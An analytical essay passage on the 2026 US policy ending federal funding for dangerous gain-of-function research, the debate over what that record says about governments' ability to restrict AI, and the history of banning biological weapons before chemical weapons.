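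After the grant arrives, the university committee checks the project at least once a year. If the research might have become DGOF at any point, the investigator must stop at once and tell the university and the funding agency within 24 hours. Each year, the review body may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which investigators attested that their research was not of concern. These audits seem necessary, because otherwise the system would depend on researchers volunteering for months of extra paperwork.

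Agencies can cancel current grants and bar offenders, including universities as well as individual scientists, from federal life-science funding for up to five years. Grant holders must also accept that their compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them, which exposes them to the False Claims Act. That law lets the government recover triple damages from people who obtain its money by making false statements.

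### What remains legal

| Kind of research | Treatment under the 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| DGOF research with federal money | No funding |
| Potential DGOF research with federal money | Funding possible after both reviews |
| Design on a computer only, with federal money | Allowed, unless a country, institution or person of concern takes part |
| Either kind of DGOF research with private money, at an institution that receives federal life-science funds | Allowed, but the institution must identify it and report it every year |
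| Either kind with private money, at other institutions | Allowed; the government encourages similar oversight and may hold its absence against later applicants |

The drafters knew about the gap for private money. The policy's first footnote acknowledges that stopping all DGOF research by US entities will require further legislation, and says that officials from several agencies will explore ways to deal with private funding. A company that takes no federal money could repeat the 2011 experiments without breaking this policy, although older rules on keeping and exporting dangerous pathogens would still apply.

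The policy also deliberately exempts work done only on computers. A federally funded team may build and use software that designs new forms of a pathogen, as long as nobody makes the result. If a proposal includes making it, the ordinary rules apply. For the software itself, the policy relies on a group of officials who will monitor how AI and biology interact. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* noted that the administration was also promoting AI in biotechnology through its Genesis Mission programme.

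A few rules go beyond federal grants. In 2023, for example, Florida prohibited research in the state that is reasonably likely to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, including in private laboratories. In 2024 Senator Rand Paul introduced a bill to create a permanent board that could block federal funding for risky life-science research. If passed, the law would be harder for a later president to undo than a White House policy, but it would not cover privately funded research either.

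The United States has more influence over the foreign research it funds than over other research abroad. The 2026 policy cuts off federal money for life-science research in countries of concern or by foreign institutions and people of concern, even if the research has nothing to do with making pathogens more dangerous. It also encourages other governments to end DGOF research. When the policy came out, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, one of its strongest supporters, was still telling Europeans that it was their turn to act.

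### What was in force by December 2026

The policy gives agencies 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance to research institutions, and 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to publish guidance on how they will change their own funding and review procedures. Universities also have 180 days to set up their committees, so UNL's *Federal policy updates for life sciences researchers* told scientists at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln to expect full implementation by 17 January. News reports gave the impression that the ban would begin at the earlier deadline. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* said the policy was due to be implemented in mid-November.

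The 2025 suspension stays in place until the agencies have published their guidance and the review body exists. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirmed this on 28 July, and NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the projects as paused in early September. There is no sign that NIH had restarted them by the beginning of December, although an agency can publish guidance without attracting much attention.

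The temporary suspension is stricter than the permanent policy because it stops potential DGOF research as well as the prohibited kind. When the new system is complete, the NIH will be able to send the paused projects for review and fund some of them again.

The policy is based on an executive order and on parts of a spending law that Congress passed in December 2022. The White House must review the policy at least every four years. A new administration could weaken it sooner, much as the Trump administration discarded the 2024 policy, and would not need a vote in Congress.

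### Whether the wording is too vague

Nearly everyone who criticised the policy complained about its breadth. ASM (2026) warned that it could shut down several categories of research that the country needs to respond to outbreaks. The society also found the distinction between DGOF and potential DGOF research ambiguous, and the penalties high for such unclear rules. Lipsitch was more measured. Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, quoted him as saying that the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how officials implement it. He seems to have preferred the 2024 policy, which banned nothing.

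Wain-Hobson replied to ASM in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now. He called the society's complaint nonsense, because most of the seven outcomes come from the Fink report, a well-known 2004 study of dual-use biology, so microbiologists have had more than twenty years to get used to them. He also welcomed the category of potential DGOF research, since no one can list in advance everything that biologists will do.

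This answer is weaker than it looks because the list is now used differently. The Fink committee wanted experts to discuss certain experiments before anyone did them, and a vague list does little harm if the worst result is an unnecessary meeting. The same words now decide whether a scientist can get federal money at all. A broad definition had already led to the suspension of dozens of grants in 2025, which suggests that ASM's worry is realistic.

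Another critic, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, told *Science* that she thought the policy was meant to "put a chill" on infectious-disease research in general. Wain-Hobson asked why the NIH would want to chill research it pays for. That is a fair reply to the claim about motives, but a policy can discourage research without anyone intending it. Investigators can lose their funding for failing to recognise and report DGOF research they did not anticipate. A cautious scientist might avoid a useful project because nobody has defined precisely what counts as DGOF research.

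### Whether a ban makes people safer

Some specialists would object to a ban even if it were perfectly worded. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in facilities and training so that researchers can do the work safely. Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection control at a California hospital, argued in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that medicine has to keep studying the most dangerous pathogens to prevent infections. The consultant Brenna Doran asked which gap in the existing safeguards another committee would fill, and who would choose its members.

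Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, defended the policy in *The Wall Street Journal*. In the article, quoted by Nextgov and Wain-Hobson, he called it shocking that scientific leaders had promoted these experiments as a way to reduce the risk of pandemics. He argued that some categories of research are too risky to pursue, that everyone in biomedical research must assess risks, and that the government must hold them accountable for doing so. He compared the new rules to the care taken by Enrico Fermi, who, before starting the first nuclear chain reaction in 1942, worked out that it could not blow up Chicago.

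The comparison with Fermi isn't very apt, because he could use physics to calculate how the reaction would behave, whereas nobody can calculate from a virus's genes how far it would spread among people. Under the policy, experts judge whether a risk is substantial, and the probability doesn't have to be zero. The better argument for a ban is that the harm from an escaped pandemic virus would fall on millions of people who never agreed to the experiment, so society may reasonably refuse to fund it even if an accident is unlikely. Better training, which Segal recommends, makes an accident less likely but doesn't limit the damage if one happens.

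Much also depends on how useful the prohibited experiments are, which the public exchange in July and August did little to settle. The critics mostly defended research on dangerous pathogens in general, nearly all of which remains eligible for funding in principle. Wain-Hobson mostly attacked a much smaller set of experiments, such as the H5N1 work and the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus. Both sides could be right if officials apply the policy narrowly.

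### Who brought it about

Lipsitch and others had been making the scientific case for tighter rules since the H5N1 dispute, years before it prevailed. Their early efforts contributed to a pause, but the review procedure that replaced it handled few cases. After the Covid pandemic, administrations of both parties tightened the rules. So the pandemic probably explains why the government acted, and why it would have done so under either party. It doesn't explain why the result was a ban, because the Biden administration responded to the same pandemic with more reviews.

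The difference came from the change of administration in 2025 and its supporters' beliefs about the pandemic. Many Republicans think that the Covid virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, and they blame Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH's infectious-disease institute when it funded research there. Bhattacharya had himself quarrelled with Fauci over how to respond to Covid. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced the ban in Bhattacharya's name, as part of a promise about oversight he had made at his confirmation hearing. The optimists' critics had described the NIH as an obstacle in 2022, but its director now wanted the policy.

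The laboratory theory could have this effect whether or not it was true. The Los Angeles Times opinion column *Trump administration renews its attack on Anthony Fauci with a discredited claim* (2026) argues that no scientific evidence for a leak has ever emerged and that the evidence for an origin in wildlife has kept growing. Wain-Hobson considers the question open but leans towards a laboratory origin. The dispute continued well after the policy came out. On 18 November 2026, Bhattacharya demanded an investigation into who had really written an influential 2020 paper that rejected a laboratory origin, and suggested that the journal might retract it.

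This history suggests that the ban owed more to a political opportunity that biosafety advocates were ready for than to a campaign that wore down its opponents. The advocates had supplied the arguments and much of the vocabulary, but the opportunity came from the pandemic, anger at Fauci and the election result. The policy's connection to one party's account of Covid may also make it less secure, since a later administration could treat it as part of a partisan feud and overlook the better reasons for it.

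People concerned with AI played at most a small part. Open Philanthropy's grant to Lipsitch may have helped an important critic keep working, but nothing suggests that AI campaigners organised for the executive order or the policy that followed. The closest they came to intervening was in June 2026, a month before the policy appeared, when Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed an open letter about biological weapons. Nextgov reported that the signatories warned that AI could erode the knowledge barriers that have kept such weapons out of the wrong hands. They asked lawmakers to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders and keep records, a rule that would also cover customers without federal grants.

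## What the gain-of-function record says about governing AI

For four years before the US prohibition, pessimists about AI policy treated the lack of a ban on gain-of-function research as evidence of what governments would do about AI. The best-known example of this argument is Wentworth's question to Critch under *Pivotal Act Intentions*. Wentworth reasoned that the world already had plenty of ideas for regulating gain-of-function research and plenty of frightening demonstrations of it, but still had no ban. Critch's plan would produce more ideas and demonstrations for AI, so it didn't seem to supply whatever was missing. Wentworth also thought pathogens were a much easier problem than AI.

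Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, writing as So8res (2022), extended the argument to disasters in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*. A warning shot here is a limited disaster that alerts people to a larger danger, and many people hoped that one would make governments take AI seriously. Soares replied that Covid had been a warning shot for biology. By his count, it had killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, while the economic interest behind gain-of-function research amounted to about half a dozen researchers who thought it was cool.

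Early in 2021, Soares advised effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, to treat pandemic policy as practice for AI. By October 2022, he thought they had achieved almost nothing. Governments still paid for risky gain-of-function research and put little into the vaccine infrastructure that might help in the next pandemic.

He considered two reasons for hope. One was that AI might need only small and imprecise interventions, a view he said he didn't really understand. The other was that advisers gain influence as they become more senior. He had some sympathy for this, but thought anyone who relied on it should explain why reasonable advisers would have so much more influence in 2041 than in 2021.

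Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, turned Wentworth's question into a challenge to find a single model that explains why governments were funding gain-of-function research and also predicts that they would react helpfully to AGI. He could think of only two candidates. Perhaps almost nobody near government was working to defund the pathogen research, whereas many people would work on AI, but that difference in effort would itself need explaining. Or the outcome may depend on who happens to hold which office, in which case people should collect more examples to get a base rate, find out what improves the odds, and try it on pathogens too. The challenge is useful because it stops optimists from inventing a separate excuse for each failure.

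### Failing at an easy task and managing a hard one

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, argued in the most popular reply to Soares's post that a government can be competent at one task and incompetent at another that is objectively easier. Covid was only one example, so he thought people should keep some hope, perhaps 10%, that governments would behave sanely about AGI. He also asked for the best counterexamples.

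A commenter called Mau raised the nuclear counterexample, arguing that without intervention states would have had much stronger reasons to build nuclear weapons than anyone has to do gain-of-function research. Another commenter, LawrenceC, agreed that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons was probably the harder task, but pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to limit it and could coerce smaller states that relied on them for security.

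The example refutes a strict rule about easier and harder tasks, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that most pessimists need. As one of them put it, being unable to do things that seem easy is surely some evidence of being unable to do things that seem hard. Mau agreed, but thought this evidence fell far short of showing that policy probably couldn't deliver what AI safety needs.

Yudkowsky described another way nuclear weapons differ from AI. In his account, AI generates more and more wealth until, at some unpredictable point, it causes a global catastrophe. Nuclear weapons were not a growing source of wealth, so the great powers could keep their own and deny them to others without losing income. Non-proliferation is therefore better evidence that a few strong states can restrain everyone else than that they can restrain themselves.

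Participants mentioned other successes, including fixing computers before the year 2000, tracking dangerous asteroids and the US programme that helped to secure Soviet weapons after the Cold War. Someone who had followed pandemic policy in Britain came away thinking that influencing government was easy and neglected, so Soares's "approximately nothing" may describe the United States better than other countries. But a list of remembered successes can't provide a base rate, because nobody was listing the failures with the same care. LawrenceC suspected a bias in the other direction, since people may not notice many of the sensible things governments do.

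Kaj Sotala, another commenter, recalled research by Anders Sandberg which found that things are easy to ban if nobody really wants them. By that rule, AI is about as hard to ban as anything can be. But the rule also suggests that governments would have quickly banned the disputed pathogen research, since hardly anyone outside virology wanted it, and they didn't. Either the rule is wrong or a small group can protect something it wants badly.

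### Threats to states and the chip controls

One reply to Byrnes offered the kind of model he had asked for, in which governments respond to threats to themselves. On this account, Covid was terrible for people but left states relatively stronger, so officials did not see gain-of-function research as especially dangerous, though they would see an AI that could overthrow a government that way. A commenter in the earlier discussion objected that Covid had strained the politics and economies of both the United States and China, and that a deadlier disease would do worse.

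Even if the model is right, it predicts only that governments will react, and its proponent conceded that the reaction could be helpful, harmful or random. A state that regards AI as a source of power might respond by trying to get it first. One critic of Soares's optimistic commenters thought that officials who took AI seriously in 2022 were already doing this. If nobody could control the resulting system, the United States would gain little by building it before China.

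On 7 October 2022, the day after Soares posted, the US government restricted sales of advanced computing chips and chip-making equipment to China. This is the best evidence that governments would treat AI differently from gain-of-function research. According to a press report quoted in *US restricts GPU sales to China*, suppliers would need a special licence, and officials expected to refuse most applications. A participant in the debate argued that this should end the comparison with pathogens, because the government had adopted a costly and unprecedented policy on AI and had done nothing on that scale about gain-of-function research.

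The controls showed that a government would impose large commercial costs because of AI, but not that it would restrain its own developers. They were meant to hold back a rival, and they left American companies free to build whatever they liked. The policy also had loopholes. Nvidia reportedly designed a chip for China, the A800, that met the wording of the rules but probably not their intent.

By early 2026 the United States had loosened its own controls. The Council on Foreign Relations' *New AI Chip Export Policy* argued that the new regulation would let China's AI industry close the gap in return for modest gains for a few American chip companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cited an estimate that Chinese buyers could obtain just under a million of Nvidia's H200 chips. That was more than twice the number of comparable chips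 Chinese factories were likely to make that year.

The government also tightened some AI policy. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) reported that in June the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Claude Fable 5, then the most powerful model available, and Anthropic took it offline. But the contrast that impressed people in 2022 is now much smaller. Six months after the government relaxed its most expensive AI policy, it adopted its strictest policy on pathogens.

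### How much one case can prove

Much of this disagreement is about how closely the two problems are linked, and Bayes' rule shows why that matters. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that governments are able to restrict dangerous AI. If they are able, the chance that they ban dangerous pathogen research is 80%. If they are not, it is 40%. (These figures are invented too. They are lower than in the earlier example because they don't assume a serious campaign.)

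If governments ban the research, the estimate for AI should rise to

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20) = 67%.

If they don't, it should fall to

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.30) = 25%.

How much the evidence should change the estimate depends on the gap between the two likelihoods. The next table keeps the 80% fixed and varies the chance of a pathogen ban in a world where governments can't restrict AI.

| Chance of a pathogen ban if governments can't restrict AI | Estimate for AI after a ban | Estimate for AI after no ban |
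|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 18% |
| 40% | 67% | 25% |
| 60% | 57% | 33% |
| 75% | 52% | 44% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% |

Soares's argument works only if the number in the left-hand column is low. If the same legislatures, agencies and habits of mind decide both questions, governments that can't manage AI will rarely manage pathogens, and the pathogen case is very informative. Kokotajlo's reply implies a higher number. If the result depends mostly on who is in office or how hard one profession lobbies, a ban is about equally likely whether or not governments can manage AI, and people learn almost nothing from it.

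Whatever number someone chooses, the evidence must be able to move their estimate in either direction. With the original figures, the overall chance of a ban is 60%, and the average of the two possible estimates, weighted by how likely each outcome is, equals the starting estimate of 50%. A pessimist who counted the lack of a ban against AI policy in 2022 must therefore count a ban in its favour. The two changes can differ in size, because success on an easier problem is weaker evidence than failure.

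The calculation also separates the ability to restrict something from good judgement about what to restrict. One commenter under Soares's post thought a gain-of-function ban would be a mistake and praised governments for not adopting one in a panic. Someone with that view could accept that the US policy makes AI restrictions more likely and still conclude that those restrictions are more likely to be bad.

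### Whether the US policy is the ban people meant

The pessimists had asked for different things. Byrnes was puzzled that governments were still funding the research, and said defunding it should be far easier than dealing with AGI. The United States has now largely defunded it. Wain-Hobson reads the prohibition as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

Wentworth and Soares set a higher standard. Wentworth asked about governments acting jointly, and Soares wrote about global bans, or some better form of coordination that biosecurity experts might prefer. A funding rule in one country does not meet either description. The policy, as quoted by CIDRAP, states that some research should not happen "domestically or abroad in any circumstance", but it works by withholding American money.

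The 2026 policy is weaker than a 2021 Senate bill that pessimists cited in 2022 as an example of failure. As one of them described it, the bill would have denied federal funding to institutions that did any gain-of-function research. The 2026 policy lets a university keep its federal grants while it does the same work with private money, provided it reports the work.

A funding bar is weaker evidence than a ban, because a government that could never control AI might still stop paying for a few experiments. If a funding bar had an 80% chance in a world where governments can restrict AI and a 60% chance in a world where they can't, its adoption multiplies the odds that they can by 80/60, or four-thirds. That should raise a 25% estimate from before July 2026 to 31%, a 50% estimate to 57%, and a 75% estimate to 80%.

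### What the delay shows

The prohibition came fifteen years after the flu experiments and more than six years after the pandemic began. Even if the funding bar counts as a full ban, the delay makes the optimists' case weaker than the result alone would suggest.

Dividing the chances of a ban by date shows why. Suppose that if governments can restrict AI, there was a 50% chance that they would ban the pathogen research by 2022 and a 30% chance that they would do so in the following four years. If they can't, the chances were 10% and 30%. The totals are still 80% and 40%. Someone who was initially 50% confident that governments can restrict AI should have dropped to 36% in 2022, when there was no ban. After a ban in 2026, they should return to 50%, because a ban in those last four years was equally likely whether or not governments can restrict AI.

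On these figures, the pessimists were right to be discouraged in 2022 and should now return to the view they held before then, but the optimists have no more support than when they started. Other figures would give different results. Still, a quick response to a clear danger is probably better evidence of competence than one slow enough for several elections and a good deal of luck to affect the outcome.

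The delay also matters in its own right. Soares's title was about whether warning shots would change the picture for AI. If an AI disaster led to a funding rule six years later, that would be a real response, but it could easily come too late. Six years is twice the three years in Christiano's warning.

### How far each side should move

Soares can no longer say that governments have done approximately nothing about gain-of-function research. His complaint about the neglect of vaccines still applies, because the policy stops some experiments but doesn't fund vaccines. About $30 billion for pandemic preparedness dropped out of President Biden's main spending bill, and the policy doesn't replace that money.

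The policy's history gives little support to the hope that advisers will gain influence over time. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* described the May 2024 policy as the result of a long, technical dispute among experts. That dispute produced a review system, but the prohibition came from an election. Decades of patient work might still produce influential AI advisers.

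That fits Byrnes's suggestion that much depends on who holds power at the time. It is mildly hopeful for AI, since an unexpected opportunity might come there too. But it also means the two likelihoods are close together, so the success with pathogens is weaker evidence about AI than it first appears.

Optimists should find one part of the record more encouraging, because a disputed disaster can apparently lead to a general restriction even when many people blame one person. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, predicted in 2022 that people would explain away an AI warning shot, for example by saying that one company's chief executive was evil. Another commenter thought that governments would act on gain-of-function research if somebody found strong technical evidence that Covid came from a laboratory. No such evidence appeared, and many supporters of restrictions did blame one man, Anthony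 Fauci, but they still got a rule against a whole category of research.

The 2026 policy shouldn't change anyone's view much under a narrower version of the pessimists' argument. When a critic listed cases in which governments had responded well to threats, a defender of Soares answered that the pandemic had instead tested whether effective altruists could make a government perform much better than usual. The defender thought AI would require that because it is harder than anything governments have handled before. People worried about AI had little to do with the 2026 policy, so it is almost no evidence that they can influence governments. It isn't strong evidence that they can't, either, since most of them were working on something else.

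None of the main participants seems to have returned to the argument in public since July 2026. Wentworth's small concession came in 2023 and concerned government action on AI, not pathogens. In 2022, a reader had asked whether restrictions on gain-of-function research within a year would noticeably change Soares's estimate of how much a warning shot would help. This was a good question because, without an answer in advance, pessimists can now say that a funding bar isn't a ban, and optimists can say that it is. The next test will probably be whether Congress extends the prohibition to privately funded research, or whether another large funder such as the European Union adopts one. Both sides could still say beforehand how much either event would change their minds.

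## Banning biological weapons before chemical weapons

In the late 1960s, governments faced a choice much like the one in Yudkowsky's challenge. They wanted to abolish both biological and chemical weapons, and biological weapons looked easier to ban. Armies had rarely used biological weapons, which spread disease, while chemical weapons, which injure people with poison, had caused more than a million casualties in the First World War. Britain proposed banning biological weapons first, but critics feared that a chemical ban would then never come.

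Carry-over should have been high here because the 1925 Geneva Protocol had banned the use of both kinds of weapon in war, and the same diplomats, and in many armies the same units, dealt with both. AI and pathogen research have far less in common.

The Protocol let states make and store the weapons, and many parties had reserved the right to use them in retaliation. In a paper dated 6 August 1968, the British delegation to the disarmament conference in Geneva suggested a new treaty that would ban the production of biological weapons as well as their use. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's history *CB Disarmament Negotiations, 1920-1970* (1971) reprints the paper. Britain argued that states disagreed about whether the Protocol covered tear gas, and that some would not give up chemical weapons while they feared an enemy might use them. It also conceded that nobody could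 properly verify a ban on either kind of weapon. For biological weapons, it thought the choice was between a treaty without verification and no treaty.

British officials had been less hopeful a year earlier. In a letter to a scientist who had proposed a germ warfare treaty, the United Kingdom Mission to the United Nations (1967) agreed that biological disarmament ought to be easier. But the writer expected the Soviet Union to refuse adequate inspection and the United States to refuse a treaty without it.

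### The objections to separation

The Soviet Union replied that Britain was reopening settled questions and might destroy the Protocol without replacing it with anything better. In 1969 it added that a separate biological treaty could intensify the chemical arms race. Sweden also wanted to keep the two kinds of weapon together, and thought a new promise never to use biological weapons could be risky if it left out chemical ones. France feared that any solution for chemical weapons would be "postponed indefinitely". Other critics pointed to the partial nuclear test ban of 1963, whose parties had promised further talks and then kept testing underground.

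The socialist states and many non-aligned ones also argued for taking the harder problem first. They said that if either kind of weapon deserved priority, it was chemical weapons, because armies had already used them with disastrous effects, whereas most experts considered biological weapons to be of little military use. In August 1970 the conference's twelve non-aligned members declared that negotiators should continue to deal with both together. The Soviet Union took this as support for a single treaty, while the United States took it as compatible with two. Argentina, one of the twelve, said that it supported neither side.

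James Leonard, the US delegate, answered the critics two days later, according to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Ninety-First Meeting* (1970). He argued that eliminating either class of weapon would strengthen the Protocol, because states would be less likely to use weapons they no longer had. He also argued that a state that gave up biological weapons would not make more chemical ones to compensate, since the two served different military purposes. The United States had stopped producing biological weapons and was not producing lethal chemical ones either.

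These are good answers to the narrow claims about the Protocol and the arms race, but they don't address the worry about losing pressure for a chemical ban. SIPRI's *The Prevention of CBW* (1971) put that worry best. It argued that public concern about both kinds of weapon, provoked largely by the American use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam, seemed to be near its peak, giving governments a rare opportunity to act on both before the concern faded. The book compared a biological treaty to recent "cosmetic" agreements, which banned things that states hardly wanted to do and gave the public an impression of progress. But it also argued that this treaty would have more substance than most of them, because it might end secret programmes and prevent future ones.

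Neither superpower seems to have been ready for a chemical ban. Leonard admitted that his government didn't know what adequate verification would look like. The Soviet Union and its allies rejected routine international inspection, and their draft treaty on both kinds of weapon could not take effect until every permanent member of the Security Council had ratified it. France and China were not taking part in the negotiations, so either could have blocked the treaty indefinitely. Some states may have insisted on a joint treaty because they didn't expect to get one.

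### Why biological weapons were easier

Biological weapons were easier to ban mainly because the great powers saw little use for them. Their effects take days to appear and are hard to control, so the weapons are of little help on a battlefield. American officials also thought that responding to a biological attack with biological weapons would be irrational. *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons*, a technical review, reports that the great powers had no comparable doubts about chemical weapons.

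On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced all methods of biological warfare and restricted the US programme to defensive research. Three months later he extended this to toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce. He also renounced the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemical weapons, but kept the chemical stockpile as a deterrent. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* links his decision to growing pressure at home and abroad over tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam. If that is right, concern about chemical warfare led the United States to give up biological weapons.

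Nixon's decision removed the deadlock that the British letter had predicted in 1967. In 1968 the US delegate had still called verification of a biological ban a serious problem. Once the United States had decided that it didn't want these weapons even if an enemy kept them, its officials no longer considered inspection necessary. A biological ban was still just as hard to verify, because a laboratory can grow the same organism for a vaccine or for a weapon. Britain thought that no inspection system could be fully effective. An agreement was possible because the United States no longer cared much whether others cheated on a biological ban, though it still cared about cheating on a chemical one.

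### Why the Soviet Union accepted two treaties

On 30 March 1971 the Soviet Union and its allies submitted a draft that covered only biological weapons and toxins. *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*, sent to Henry Kissinger the same day, called this a substantial shift towards the American position. The Soviet ambassador had earlier hinted that his government could change its position once the United States ratified the Geneva Protocol, and Guhin thought the Soviets now expected ratification fairly soon. They had also obtained a commitment to negotiate in good faith on chemical weapons. Guhin's explanation is an American guess about Soviet motives, but it fits the Soviet Union's long campaign to get the United States into the Protocol.

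The superpowers submitted identical drafts on 5 August. Britain refused to sponsor the result, according to a *Financial Times* headline listed in CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*. The new text omitted Britain's explicit ban on use and its provision for the UN Secretary-General to investigate alleged attacks. The General Assembly approved the treaty in December by 110 votes to none. France abstained, partly because it thought the treaty might weaken the Protocol's ban on chemical weapons. China, which had not taken part, later called the treaty a "sham" for leaving chemical weapons out.

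American ratification took longer than Guhin expected. According to an official history that the U.S. Department of State published with the treaty's text, a Senate committee held the treaty back because it first wanted to settle whether the Geneva Protocol covered herbicides and tear gas. The Senate approved both agreements in December 1974. The dispute about chemicals had delayed approval of the treaty by about two years, even though diplomats had already separated the easier problem of biological weapons.

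### What the two treaties achieved

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | April 1972 | January 1993 |
| Entered into force | March 1975 | April 1997 |
| Parties | 189 | 193 |
| Declarations | Data exchanges agreed from 1986, not legally binding | Compulsory for weapons and relevant industry |
| Inspections | None; complaints go to the Security Council | Routine visits, and challenge inspections that any party can request |
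| Permanent body | A small support unit, agreed in 2006 | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, in The Hague |
| Stocks destroyed | No verified total | About 72,300 tonnes, all that members had declared, by July 2023 |

The biological treaty gave its parties nine months to destroy their weapons or divert them to peaceful purposes, but no inspector checked whether they did. American agencies certified that they had complied by the end of 1975. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositaries, kept an offensive programme. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* recounts that by early 1975 the Soviet Union had launched a project called FERMENT to develop weapons with recombinant DNA.

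In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The US Defense Intelligence Agency said the accident gave reason to suspect that the work there exceeded what the treaty allowed. It explained that such suspicions are hard to prove because studies of how a germ infects people or behaves in the air can serve either public health or warfare. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992.

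The chemical treaty is much stronger than the biological one, although it has not ended chemical warfare. Syria joined in 2013, and the treaty organisation's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on a town in 2017. The biological treaty has no inspectors who could carry out such an investigation.

### Whether Article IX did any work

The biological treaty's drafters tried to address the fear that it would delay a chemical ban. The preamble calls the agreement "a first possible step" towards a chemical ban. In Article IX, each party undertakes to "continue negotiations in good faith with a view to reaching early agreement" on such a ban. Article XII provides for a conference after five years to review the treaty and progress in those negotiations.

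The two treaties opened for signature almost 21 years apart, so agreement on chemical weapons did not come early. UNIDIR's *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide to the talks, lists several drafts from the 1970s, bilateral US-Soviet negotiations from 1976 to 1980, and an American draft in 1984. Multilateral negotiations began in 1980, the year of the first review conference. The review may have helped a little, but the superpowers had already been negotiating for four years, and chemical weapons had been on the Geneva agenda before Article IX existed.

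The article set no deadline and no penalty. A state angry about the slow chemical talks could withdraw from the biological treaty, but it would then be reclaiming the right to make weapons it presumably wanted everyone to give up. The article also did not bind France or China until they joined the treaty in 1984.

Negotiators had considered tying the biological and chemical bans together more closely. In 1970 Morocco proposed a single treaty banning both kinds of weapon. The biological part would take effect at once, and the chemical part would follow when the parties had agreed on verification, which they would have to do within a fixed period. Nepal suggested combining a biological ban with a moratorium on chemical weapons. Either proposal would have given supporters of a chemical ban something more definite to enforce. But a deadline can't make governments agree on inspections, and the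 United States would probably have refused a moratorium that it couldn't verify.

Article IX probably helped the biological weapons treaty more than the chemical one. Governments that had spent three years resisting separate treaties could tell themselves and their publics that they had not abandoned the chemical ban, which made the easier agreement more acceptable. This is some evidence for SIPRI's suspicion that such promises are partly cosmetic.

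### Whether separation delayed the chemical ban

Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov, a Russian professor of international law, viewed separation favourably in a 2021 introduction to the biological treaty for the UN's legal library. He called the link between the two kinds of weapon a stumbling block and noted that removing it made the biological treaty possible. The chemical treaty's preamble later recognised the biological treaty's aims. The fear that separation would weaken the Protocol also seems to have been wrong. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, counted 146 parties in April 2025 and credited the Protocol with preparing the way to eliminate both kinds of weapon. The United States finally joined the Protocol in 1975 as part of the same push that brought it into the biological treaty.

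The argument for delaying the biological treaty is that it used up public concern about Vietnam that might otherwise have produced a ban on both kinds of weapons. This is plausible, but it assumes that a joint treaty was achievable in the early 1970s, and the two superpowers' positions suggest that it wasn't. Withholding the biological treaty would also have given its critics little to bargain with. The United States had already renounced biological weapons, so it had no reason to make concessions on chemical weapons to get a biological ban. The Soviet Union evidently placed little value on a ban it intended to break.

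The United States also showed little sign of the predicted chemical arms race. It made no new lethal chemical munitions from 1969 until 1987. The Soviet Union, which had warned of such a race, kept producing them until about the same time.

A third explanation is that the first treaty made little difference either way. *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons* attributes most disarmament initiatives partly to great powers trying to restrain a rival's progress or make up for their own technical failures. On this account, states abandoned biological weapons when they seemed impractical and would abandon chemical ones when their interests changed. The timing fits this explanation, since the chemical talks advanced quickly only in the late 1980s, when the Cold War was ending and the Soviet Union accepted challenge inspections. This explanation seems the most convincing of the three,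 although one pair of treaties can't show what would have happened if negotiators had kept the two kinds of weapons together.

If so, the ban on biological weapons was weak evidence about whether chemical weapons could be banned, because governments could give up a weapon they considered nearly useless while intending to keep a useful one.

### What negotiators learned

Separating the two bans may have done the most obvious harm to biological weapons control, the easier problem. Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Biological Weapons Arms Control* says that, after the treaty came into force, arms-control specialists largely believed biological warfare "had been removed from the scene". They later found it very hard to add the checks that the original negotiators had left out. Government experts began studying verification after the 1991 review conference, and formal talks on a legally binding protocol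 began in 1995. The United States withdrew its support in 2001, partly because, according to *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat*, it thought the protocol would give a false impression that an international body could verify a biological programme.

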